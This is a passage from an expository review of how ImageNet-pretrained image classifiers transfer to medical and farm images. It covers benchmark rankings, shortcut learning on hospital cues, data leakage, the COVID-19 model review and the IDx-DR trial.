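| 1.3 million ImageNet photographs | 83.8 | 71.9 | 78.9 | 85.2 |
| 142 million photographs | 83.6 | 69.1 | 79.3 | 76.6 |
| None | 79.9 | 63.3 | 78.5 | not given |

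UltraDINO had the highest score in every column. Its lead was several points where labels were scarce and almost nothing with 942 labelled images. Pretraining on a hundred times more photographs did not help. USFM usually did worse than the networks trained on photographs, so pretraining on medical images is not enough by itself. Its very low score with frozen layers may be due more to its training method than to its images. It learned by filling in hidden parts of an image, and networks trained that way often do badly when frozen.

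*From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, 2026) examines how closely the pretraining images have to match those in the final task. Krones took a small vision transformer with ImageNet weights, pretrained it further on 100,000 unlabelled images of one kind, and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays from a hospital near Washington. The table gives the AUC at that hospital and three others, averaged over the diseases in each test set.

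| Starting weights | Same hospital | Vietnam | Spain | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.677 | 0.591 | 0.747 | 0.625 |
| ImageNet | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| ImageNet, then chest X-rays | 0.820 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.749 |
| ImageNet, then retinal scans | 0.802 | 0.773 | 0.877 | 0.723 |
| ImageNet, then chest CT | 0.797 | 0.770 | 0.872 | 0.719 |

Further pretraining on chest X-rays helped at all four hospitals. Pretraining on CT scans, which show the same part of the body, slightly lowered the AUC at all four. Krones suggests that the network may have lost some of what it had learned from photographs. Pretraining on chest X-rays alone, starting from random weights, worked about as well as pretraining on both ImageNet and chest X-rays.

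These results look very different from those of Raghu and colleagues, who found that ImageNet weights made little difference to performance on chest X-rays. Vision transformers depend more on their starting weights than convolutional networks do, which explains part of the discrepancy. But Krones also tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ImageNet weights raised its AUC from 0.778 to 0.807 at the same hospital and from 0.779 to 0.852 in Vietnam. Training time may explain some of this gain, because pretrained networks learn faster and a short run favours them. Krones fine-tuned for only 30 passes through the images, while Raghu and colleagues' schedule for X-rays was still lowering the learning rate at the ninetieth.

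Other comparisons change several things at once. *General vs Domain-Specific CNNs* (Abedini, Rahimi and Vaziri, 2025) tested three networks on sorting brain MRI scans into three types of tumour and "no tumour". A network pretrained on medical images was right 68% of the time, while two pretrained on ImageNet were right 85% and 93% of the time. However, the three networks had different designs, and the medical one was the oldest. The two ImageNet networks differed by 8 points despite being pretrained on the same photographs, so much of the gap to the medical network could also be due to design.

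The pretraining method matters even when the images are the same. Jiang and Veeraraghavan (2026), in *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks*, pretrained networks with nine self-supervised methods on the same 10,412 CT scans, then used them to outline organs and tumours. The differences between methods were largest when labelled scans were scarce and shrank as the number grew. A study with 20 labelled images can therefore find a large effect of pretraining while one with 100,000 finds almost none, and both can be right. To isolate the effect of the images, researchers would have to keep the network, the pretraining method and the length of training the same.

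### Ranking networks on farm images

Choosing weights is a separate matter from choosing a network. Many researchers pick the design with the best ImageNet score that their computer can run, which makes sense if the order of networks on ImageNet is also their order on X-rays or leaves. A rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. Spearman's version, for n networks, is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

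where dᵢ is the difference between network *i*'s ranks in the two lists. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0.

In *A Reflection on AI Model Selection for Digital Agriculture Image Datasets*, Ockerman, Wu and colleagues trained four networks on four standard datasets and four agricultural ones. The table compares how the networks ranked on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, with how they ranked on aerial images of crops that had lost leaves.

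| Network | Rank on CIFAR-10 | Rank on leaf loss | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| VGG16 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| EfficientNet | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 16, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. Someone who used CIFAR-10 to choose a network for leaf loss would have picked the third best of the four. The networks ranked in the same order on a ten-category subset of ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but in a different order on all four farm datasets, including PlantVillage.

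Four networks are too few to prove much. Of their 24 possible orders, 5 have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the CIFAR-10 order, so a reversal this strong would happen by chance about one time in five. On PlantVillage, where AlexNet and GoogLeNet both exceeded 99%, the order of good networks may depend on a few leaf images. Ockerman and colleagues had a practical reason to keep the test small, since training one network on their farm images cost $36 in rented computing and they put the profit on an acre of American corn at $148.

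### Web photographs and images from practice

Kornblith and colleagues compared more networks, 16 in all, with top-1 accuracies on ImageNet from 71.6% to 80.8%. Because a gain of one point means more at 98% than at 50%, they converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A rise from 98% to 99% doubles the odds of a correct answer, from 49 to 99, while a rise from 50% to 51% increases them by only 4%. They averaged each network's log odds over the 12 datasets and correlated the result with its log odds on ImageNet.

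This ordinary correlation, r, also runs from −1 to 1, but it depends on the size of the differences as well as their order. It was 0.99 for networks with frozen layers and 0.96 for fine-tuned ones. For networks that started from random weights, it was 0.55 overall and only 0.29 on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, which is too low to distinguish from chance. Averaging over 12 datasets smooths out the peculiarities of each, so the relationship is likely to be weaker on a single dataset.

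The 0.99 correlation also depended on training all 16 networks on ImageNet in the same way. With the weights that other groups had published, Kornblith and colleagues found no significant correlation for frozen layers. They traced this to four choices, including dropout, in the standard recipe for Google's Inception networks. Together, these changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but changed accuracy on the other datasets by as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. A team that tuned its recipe to gain half a point on ImageNet could therefore make its frozen features much worse for other datasets. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect.

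*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, a later study that Kornblith wrote with Fang and Schmidt, reached a different conclusion. They fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet at 57% top-1 accuracy to a 2022 design at 83%, on six datasets collected for practical purposes. Over the whole range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on these datasets. Among networks above 70%, which include nearly everything since VGG in 2014, the relationship was weak. The slope in the table is the gain on the new dataset, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each extra point on ImageNet.

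| Dataset | Training images | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals in automatic cameras | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A network that is ten percentage points more accurate on ImageNet would be about 0.2 points more accurate at recognising cassava diseases. The winner of the Kaggle contest on the same photographs found a similarly small difference. MobileNet, a small network for phones, got 89.4% right, while EfficientNet B4, which is more accurate on ImageNet, got 89.5%. Only a combination of networks reached 91.3%.

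A flat line could also mean that the task is too easy to separate good networks from mediocre ones. This is probably true of the satellite images, on which every network above 60% on ImageNet had at least 98.5% accuracy. On retinopathy, networks had plenty of room to improve, but newer ImageNet designs did not help. Fang and colleagues raised their networks' scores by at least 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades, by using larger images, extra data and more varied alterations of the training photographs. With these changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890, while one network in the winning Kaggle entry scored 0.927.

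*Transfusion* had already found that CBR-Tiny, which trails ResNet-50 by more than 18 points on ImageNet, trails it by less than 0.01 in AUC on retinal photographs.

Fang and colleagues think their results differ from those of Kornblith's earlier study because the images came from different sources. All 12 of the earlier datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did, but none of the six new ones did. When they repeated the earlier test on CIFAR-10 with their own training procedure, they again found a strong correlation, so the procedure did not cause the difference. The number of training images was similar in both studies. By a statistical measure, the six new datasets also differed more from ImageNet than the 12 earlier ones did.

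This explanation fits the averages better than the individual cases. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet photographs, yet they had the steepest slope, while cassava leaves are ordinary colour photographs and had almost none. Fang and colleagues tested on images from the same collections as the training images, so they did not measure performance on a new farm or in a new clinic. Better ImageNet networks might still have an advantage there, as the larger networks did in Mustafa and colleagues' tests.

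The number of categories may matter too. Fang and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of 500 convolutional designs, in which ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on other images poorly for networks trained from random weights and better for fine-tuned networks. With random weights, the rank correlation with ImageNet was 0.97 for images of 291 insect species but −0.44 for pictures with and without power lines, so designs that did better on ImageNet tended to do worse on power lines. When the networks were trained on only two ImageNet categories instead of 1,000, the correlation with power lines rose to 0.29. Many medical and farm tasks also have just a few categories. But Fang and colleagues doubt that the number of categories explains their own results, because accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, still tracked ImageNet accuracy closely.

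For four of the six datasets, a network's average result on the other five predicted its rank more accurately than its ImageNet score did. A researcher choosing a network for cassava images might therefore learn more from how networks performed on retinal scans and wildlife camera images than from their ImageNet scores.

### A second ImageNet test set

An ImageNet score could be misleading even for everyday objects, because researchers had been tuning their networks on the same 50,000 validation images for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by making a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website (Flickr) and a similar period, and asking Mechanical Turk workers the same questions.

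Nearly every network lost between 11 and 14 points. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of some of them and their rank in the full list.

| Method | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

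The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the original images to 90% on the new ones, about the level of the contest winners five years earlier. But the models' ranking hardly changed. AlexNet led Fisher vectors by 21 points on the original images and 20 on the new ones. That lead is not a fair measure of the contest result, because the group had to write its own Fisher-vector program, which did considerably worse than the 2012 entries.

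To find the cause of the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Let S be the original test set and D the larger population of photographs it represents, and let S′ and D′ be the same for the new one. For any network,

error(S) − error(S′) = [error(S) − error(D)] + [error(D) − error(D′)] + [error(D′) − error(S′)]

The last bracket is the luck of the draw. With 10,000 images it is about one point at most, far too small to explain the drop. The first bracket measures how far researchers had fitted their networks to the original test images. If this were the main cause, newer networks should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest time to tune them. They lost slightly less. The results lie close to the line

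new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

so a network that was 10 points better than another on the original images was about 11 points better on the new ones.

The remaining explanation is the middle bracket, a difference between the two populations. The new photographs were probably a little harder, even though the group had tried to match the originals. When they built a test set from only the easiest pictures they had collected, accuracy returned almost exactly to the original level. Small decisions about which photographs to keep had moved the score by more than ten points, so a figure such as "90% accurate" depends on the test photographs as well as the network.

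*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes new labels for the validation images, which can list several objects in one photograph. Accuracy on the original labels predicted accuracy on the new ones well among the weaker half of the networks tested, but less well among the stronger half. Several networks agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. For the stronger networks, an extra point on ImageNet may only mean that a network has learned to repeat the original labellers' habits.

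### Retraining on different images

Recht and colleagues tested trained networks on new photographs. Retraining the designs from scratch on a different dataset is a harder test. Salaudeen and Hardt did this on a dataset called ImageNot, using six well-known methods that had each raised accuracy on ImageNet. The methods brought similar gains on ImageNot and ranked in the same order, although their scores were very different from those on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) discuss ImageNot in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*.

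This is stronger evidence of real progress than a second ImageNet test set can give, because a design that only suited ImageNet's photographs would have lost its advantage on ImageNot. But ImageNot is still an image classification benchmark, and six methods are few compared with the hundreds that researchers have tried on ImageNet.

### What it takes to infer progress from a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka, who are philosophers of science, ask what a researcher would have to assume to get from an ImageNet score to the claim that image classification has improved. They borrow the approach from psychological testing, where an intelligence test can be accurate about the puzzles in it and still be a poor guide to who will do a job well. In their notation, M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion:

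M(F) ∧ A → I

The measurement supports the conclusion only together with the assumptions, and broader conclusions need more of them. For ImageNet, they set out three steps.

| Step | What it claims | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The result holds for more images of the same kind | The models are independent of the test images; the images are independent draws from one population; there are enough of them |
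| Extrapolation | The result holds on other image benchmarks | Results are similar for related tasks and other sources of images; the score is informative about other ways of scoring |
| Conceptualisation | The result holds for image classification in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task; its images represent the categories; the score reflects success |

Generalisation to new images of the same kind appears well supported, though years of reusing the same test images raise some concern. Scores fail to extrapolate, falling sharply when the images change even slightly, but the rankings of models hold up much better.

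About 20% of ImageNet photographs have more than one plausible label. Top-5 error deals with this crudely, because it counts a program as correct whenever one of its five guesses matches the assigned label. Suppose a photograph shows a miniature schnauzer on a street. A program that guesses the right breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan counts as correct, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign counts as wrong. Most people would say the second program's guesses describe the picture better.

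Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet rankings are reasonable evidence of progress in computer vision, but that ImageNet scores are poor evidence of how often a network will be right on other images. Their case for rankings relies partly on a study by Kornblith and colleagues, which used 12 datasets, all from the web. Fang and colleagues' results suggest a narrower conclusion, that the ranking of networks carries over to other web photographs but is little help in choosing among good networks for retinal scans or cassava leaves.

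A hospital or farm adviser has to act on a network's output, so they need more than a ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka add conditions for acting on it that no benchmark score can satisfy alone. The rule for acting on the score has to reflect the actual costs and benefits, treat different groups of people fairly, and avoid harming the wider system in which people use it.

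## Why models with high test scores failed on new images

When Mohanty and colleagues tested their PlantVillage networks on outside pictures, accuracy fell from 99.35% to about 31%. Medical researchers later saw accuracy fall too when they tried their networks on X-rays from another hospital. Often the network had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't reliably linked to the disease. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients on one machine and everyone else on another, a network can score well by recognising the machine.

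Training favours any cue that lowers the loss, and the look of images from a particular imaging machine may be easier to learn than a faint shadow in a lung. The usual test does not reveal that a model relies on this cue, because the training and test images come from the same collection, and which machine took an image predicts the disease equally well in both sets. A larger test set from that collection would only measure the inflated score more precisely.

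### A model that recognises only the hospital

Suppose two hospitals each supply 100 X-rays to a test set. At hospital A, 34 show the disease, and at hospital B, only one does. A model ignores the lungs and scores every image from A as 1 and every image from B as 0. The AUC compares each of the 35 diseased images with each of the 165 healthy ones, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Pairs | Correct rankings |
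|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3,366 | 3,366 |
| A | A | 2,244 | 1,122 |
| B | B | 99 | 49.5 |
| B | A | 66 | 0 |
| All | All | 5,775 | 4,537.5 |

The pooled AUC is 4,537.5/5,775, or 0.79. Within either hospital every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, so the model is useless to a doctor at A or at B. For any such model,

AUC = ½ + (s − h)/2

where s is the share of diseased images that come from A and h is the share of healthy images that do. Here s is 34/35 and h is 66/165. If all the diseased images came from A and all the healthy ones from B, the AUC would be a perfect 1.

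### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied hospitals with almost exactly this imbalance. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a network pretrained on ImageNet, on X-rays from Mount Sinai, NIH or both. No patient had X-rays in both the training and test sets. They used the Indiana X-rays for external validation, which means testing on data from a source that supplied no training data. The table gives the AUCs.

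| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 at the two hospitals separately. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. This is higher than the 0.79 in the example because NIH supplied far more images than Mount Sinai, nearly all of them without pneumonia.

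The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, the highest of the three, although only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide. Training on both hospitals did not obviously make the network worse, but the pooled test gave a misleading idea of how well it would do in Indiana. The two networks trained at a single hospital scored 0.055 and 0.085 lower when tested at the other. Part of that drop may come from the labels, since Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

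Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was wrong about only 14 of 30,450 X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would not have prevented this, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the group divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

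Shortcuts also existed within one hospital. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one set of images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

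The strongest evidence that networks used such cues comes from an experiment in which the group varied how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
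| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, identifying the hospital didn't help the network, and it did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training images. The further apart the rates were, the higher the internal score and the lower the Indiana score. Choosing among these five networks by internal score would have meant picking the one that did worst in Indiana.

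### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and many took their positive and negative cases from different collections. A model can then get an AUC of 1 by recognising which collection an X-ray came from. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee tested how such models behave (University of Washington, Allen School, 2021). Other groups had mostly published instructions for building their models rather than the trained models. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team therefore built a typical model and varied it to make hundreds.

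The models did well on unseen images from their own dataset, but the Allen School reports that their accuracy fell by half on X-rays from elsewhere. The team then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text markers, arrows or the corners of the image.

A saliency map can be hard to interpret, so the team also edited the images. Swapping the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray confirmed that the models depended on them. The team then trained networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and the altered images usually fooled the models. The team had expected a dataset from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts, but models trained on one showed a similar drop in performance on outside images. Physics World reports that changing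 the data made a large difference, while the network's design mattered little.

*Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (Gichoya, 2020) tested one of the published models, COVID-Net, on two collections of chest X-rays from before the pandemic. The model had a false positive rate of 55.3% on one and 23.4% on the other. On X-rays from Emory Hospital, where laboratory tests had established who was infected, it found 61.4% of the cases, and about half of its positive results were wrong.

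### Eight background pixels

In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) looked for shortcuts by removing the leaves from the photographs, keeping only eight pixels of each, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. Noyan then trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on these pixels. The model picked the correct class out of 38 for 49.0% of test images, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. The same procedure on MNIST, a set of centred handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, gave 11.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

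The pixels mostly show grey or black paper, so their colour and brightness must differ between classes. This would happen if technicians photographed one disease on a sunny afternoon and another on a cloudy morning. Noyan calls this capture bias. It can affect the leaf as much as the paper, which could explain why Mohanty and colleagues' networks stayed above 99% after they removed the backgrounds.

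PlantVillage's classes differ in size, and a program that always answered "orange with citrus greening" would be right about 10% of the time, so the 49% should be compared with that baseline. Noyan also split the images into training and test sets at random, although the technicians had taken several pictures of each leaf, so the forest may have matched backgrounds from the same session. Some maize and squash pictures show only a section of a large leaf, and their edge pixels may contain leaf. The result is still a concern because a network trained on the full pictures has access to the same cues.

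Noyan trained the forest on a single number, the blur of each image, to show that removing the background does not remove the bias. Accuracy was 11.7% for whole images and 10.0% for leaves alone. Always naming the largest class would give 10%, so this part of the study is weak evidence.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test images gets into the training data. A brain scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same. If researchers divide the slices at random between the training and test sets, a network can classify a test slice by matching it to labelled training slices from the same patient.

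Splitting slices at random makes it almost inevitable that some patients will have images in both the training and test sets. A widely used collection of brain tumour scans has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, or about 13 each. If 80% of the slices go into the training set, the chance that it contains none of the other 12 slices from a test slice's patient is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 test images in one benchmark back to this collection and found that 192 (95.5%) had another slice from the same patient in the training set. In a second benchmark, all the traceable test images did. The 201 images were an eighth of the first benchmark's test set, so the rate for the rest is unknown.

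*Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites a study by Yağış and colleagues in which randomly dividing brain slices between training and test sets inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets. Retinal photographs can cause a similar problem when one patient's two eyes are split between the sets.

A study of lung cancer slides, *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype*, found a much smaller effect. It first split small patches of the slides at random, which put 67 of the 478 patients in both the training and test sets. The AUC was 0.92 with that split and 0.89 after the network was retrained with each patient's patches kept together. The drop may have been smaller because far fewer patients overlapped than in the brain tumour benchmarks. Such comparisons are also imperfect because, as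 *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) points out, a new split changes the images in both sets as well as whether patients overlap.

Duplicate images in plant datasets can put the same picture in both the training and test sets. *CropCop* (2026) checked 117,546 plant-health images and found 8,672 duplicate pairs, including 3,233 whose two copies were originally split between the training, validation and test sets. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) found that the New Plant Diseases dataset contains all of PlantVillage's grape images. A network trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other may therefore seem to pass an external test even though it was trained on some of the same images.

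Keeping each patient's images in the same split prevents this kind of leakage, but it does not stop a model from using clues about which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues divided their Mount Sinai and NIH data by patient, and the AUC on the pooled data was still misleading.

### The review of COVID-19 models

For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues searched for every paper from the first nine months of 2020 that described a new model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after initial screening and reviewed the 62 that passed a quality check. They concluded that none of the models had potential clinical use.

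Roberts and colleagues' 2020 preprint, which covered 61 of the papers, gives a detailed count of the problems.

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| High risk of bias in at least one area | 54 of 61 |
| No test on data from another source | 47 of 61 |
| Comparison group from a dataset of young children | 16 of 61 |
| No confidence intervals | 23 of 37 deep learning papers |

The pneumonia images came from children aged one to five and the COVID-19 images from adults, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Other groups used what the review calls "Frankenstein" datasets, which people had assembled from existing datasets and released under new names. One group reported external validation on a dataset that contained both of the datasets it had trained on. The review also cites an experiment in which researchers completely covered the lungs in the images and still detected COVID-19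 with an AUC of 0.68.

The verdict concerns the published evidence, and some models may have worked better than that evidence showed. The quality check was also strict, excluding 215 of 254 deep learning papers for poor documentation, including some in leading journals. Most of the excluded papers gave too little detail about how their developers chose the final model.

### How far the contest model is to blame

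Researchers were ranking methods on shared data before ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which adopted it in the late 1980s to judge whether the projects it funded were making progress.

Leakage violates the contest's own logic because the test images are no longer independent of the model. The organisers of the 2011 traffic sign contest had avoided it by keeping all pictures of each physical sign in the same set. But computer vision researchers did not always avoid it. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) describes leakage as prevalent in most visual datasets, so medical and agricultural researchers were not unusually careless.

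The contest model is more to blame for shortcuts, because a researcher can follow all its rules and still miss a shortcut. Zech and colleagues' score of 0.931 was a sound estimate for new X-rays from the same two hospitals in the same proportions. It would be a mistake to expect the same score at a third hospital, or among patients at only one of the two. ImageNet encouraged that mistake by making one score on held-out images the main result of a paper.

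Applied researchers also adopted ImageNet's small image size. Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels. They suspect that losing fine detail makes networks rely more on shortcuts, though they did not test this. Roberts and colleagues found that many COVID-19 papers used ImageNet's usual sizes, apparently because the pretrained networks required them and not for any medical reason.

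However, groups that used older methods made the same mistakes. In Roberts and colleagues' preprint, 8 of the 37 deep learning papers reported external validation, as did 6 of the 24 that used traditional machine learning, including two that combined both approaches. The numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that researchers using neural networks were less careful.

Small datasets contributed to these failures, particularly in 2020. Of the 32 COVID-19 diagnosis models in the review with known dataset sizes, 19 used fewer than 2,000 images for development. Researchers with few cases have a reason to combine collections, which can introduce a shortcut. But size alone does not prevent the problem, which also occurred with Zech and colleagues' 158,323 X-rays and PlantVillage's more than 54,000 photographs.

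Publication incentives are harder to assess, since neither the audit nor the review measured how much the wish to publish affected a study's design. Janizek told Physics World that papers concentrate on new network designs, although his team found that better data mattered more. Roberts and colleagues warn that when many groups compete on one public dataset, the field can overfit to it even if each group is careful. Recht and colleagues found little sign of this on ImageNet, but medical test sets are often far smaller.

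Poor study design is the most direct cause of the worst failures. Checking the ages of the comparison patients would have revealed the problem with the children's X-rays, whatever network or score the researchers used.

### Remedies and whether they work

Researchers can prevent patient leakage by assigning whole patients, rather than single images, to the training or test set. For crops, they can do the same with leaves, plants or fields. They can look for site-specific shortcuts by testing on a hospital or farm left out of training. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, which makes the hospital a less useful clue. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) tests directly for shortcuts by comparing results on the original picture, the leaf alone and the background alone.

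Adding more varied pictures helps only if the variety is not correlated with the labels. Noyan describes an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, of which 18 had only field photographs and 28 had only laboratory ones. A network could rule out many wrong answers by detecting whether a photograph was taken in a field or a laboratory.

Reporting checklists such as CLAIM, which covers AI in medical imaging, list what researchers should report about their data, training and testing. Roberts and colleagues recommend these checklists to authors and reviewers, and ask researchers to state how they kept each patient's images together when dividing the data into training and test sets.

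Recent reviews suggest that many studies still do not split their data by patient. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review of work on dental X-rays, found that only 4 of 16 publications confirmed that they had done so and that two studies reported external validation. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* found that most studies did not explicitly report a split by patient. Outside medicine, *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of waste sorting and found none that had kept all the pictures of one object together. These reviews are only a rough guide to current practice, because they include older papers and some groups may have split their data properly without saying so.

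Researchers who do use these methods have had mixed results. In *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification*, Rahman and Bagci (2026) used 5,300 dental X-rays from two clinics in Bangladesh. They divided the images by patient, then trained a network on each clinic's images and tested it on the other's. The average F1 score was 0.979 in the internal test and only 0.0077 lower at the other clinic. However, both clinics used the same equipment, so the test could not show whether the network had learned a shortcut based on the machine. The network was also less reliable at finding tooth decay, the hardest category, at the other clinic. When trained on the smaller clinic's images, it found 88% of decayed teeth at the larger one, compared with 94% in the internal test, though the 88% figure varied widely between runs.

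Large public datasets have not solved the problem for chest X-rays. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several network designs on each of four collections and tested them on the others. Every design did well on the collection it was trained on and worse on the others. The largest drops were more than 0.5 in average precision, for networks trained on the PadChest collection. Average precision depends partly on how common each disease is, so these drops do not measure only how much worse the networks were at detecting disease.

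Better data can make performance more stable, though the scores may be lower. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later X-rays from its internal source and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. At the fixed threshold its developers chose, the model found only about half of the COVID-19 cases. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found no shortcuts based on sharpness or contrast in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled, but it found both in COVIDx, a popular dataset that computer scientists had assembled. The test covered only certain kinds of shortcut, so the three datasets may still contain others.

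External validation can also miss a shortcut that is present at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. It could then pass a test at any hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs already have drains, yet miss those who still need one. Removing treated patients from the test set would reveal the failure. Youssef and colleagues, as cited by Rahman and Bagci, argue that one successful external test is not enough and that each hospital should validate a model on its own patients before using it.

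## What reached clinics and farms

Before a clinic relies on a network, someone has to find out whether the staff can take usable pictures, what happens to patients after each result, and whether patients are better off. Farmers have similar questions about a sprayer or a phone app. Researchers have studied these questions most closely in two kinds of medical screening.

### IDx-DR

Doctors can treat diabetic retinopathy if they catch it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. The Iowa company IDx built IDx-DR, a system that a family doctor's staff could use during an ordinary visit. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. Without a doctor checking them, the program reports within seconds whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist.

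The network that Gulshan and colleagues trained in 2016 graded whole photographs. IDx-DR instead has separate detectors for the signs that eye doctors look for, such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs. Most of the detectors are convolutional networks, which IDx trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led to the system's approval. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care offices in 2017. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes and used scans to measure the thickness of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the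 results. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the program beforehand and kept the company from accessing it until the trial ended.

The table gives the results for the 819 people with both a grade from the readers and an answer from the program.

| Readers' grade | Program: refer | Program: do not refer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| None or mild | 65 | 556 | 621 |

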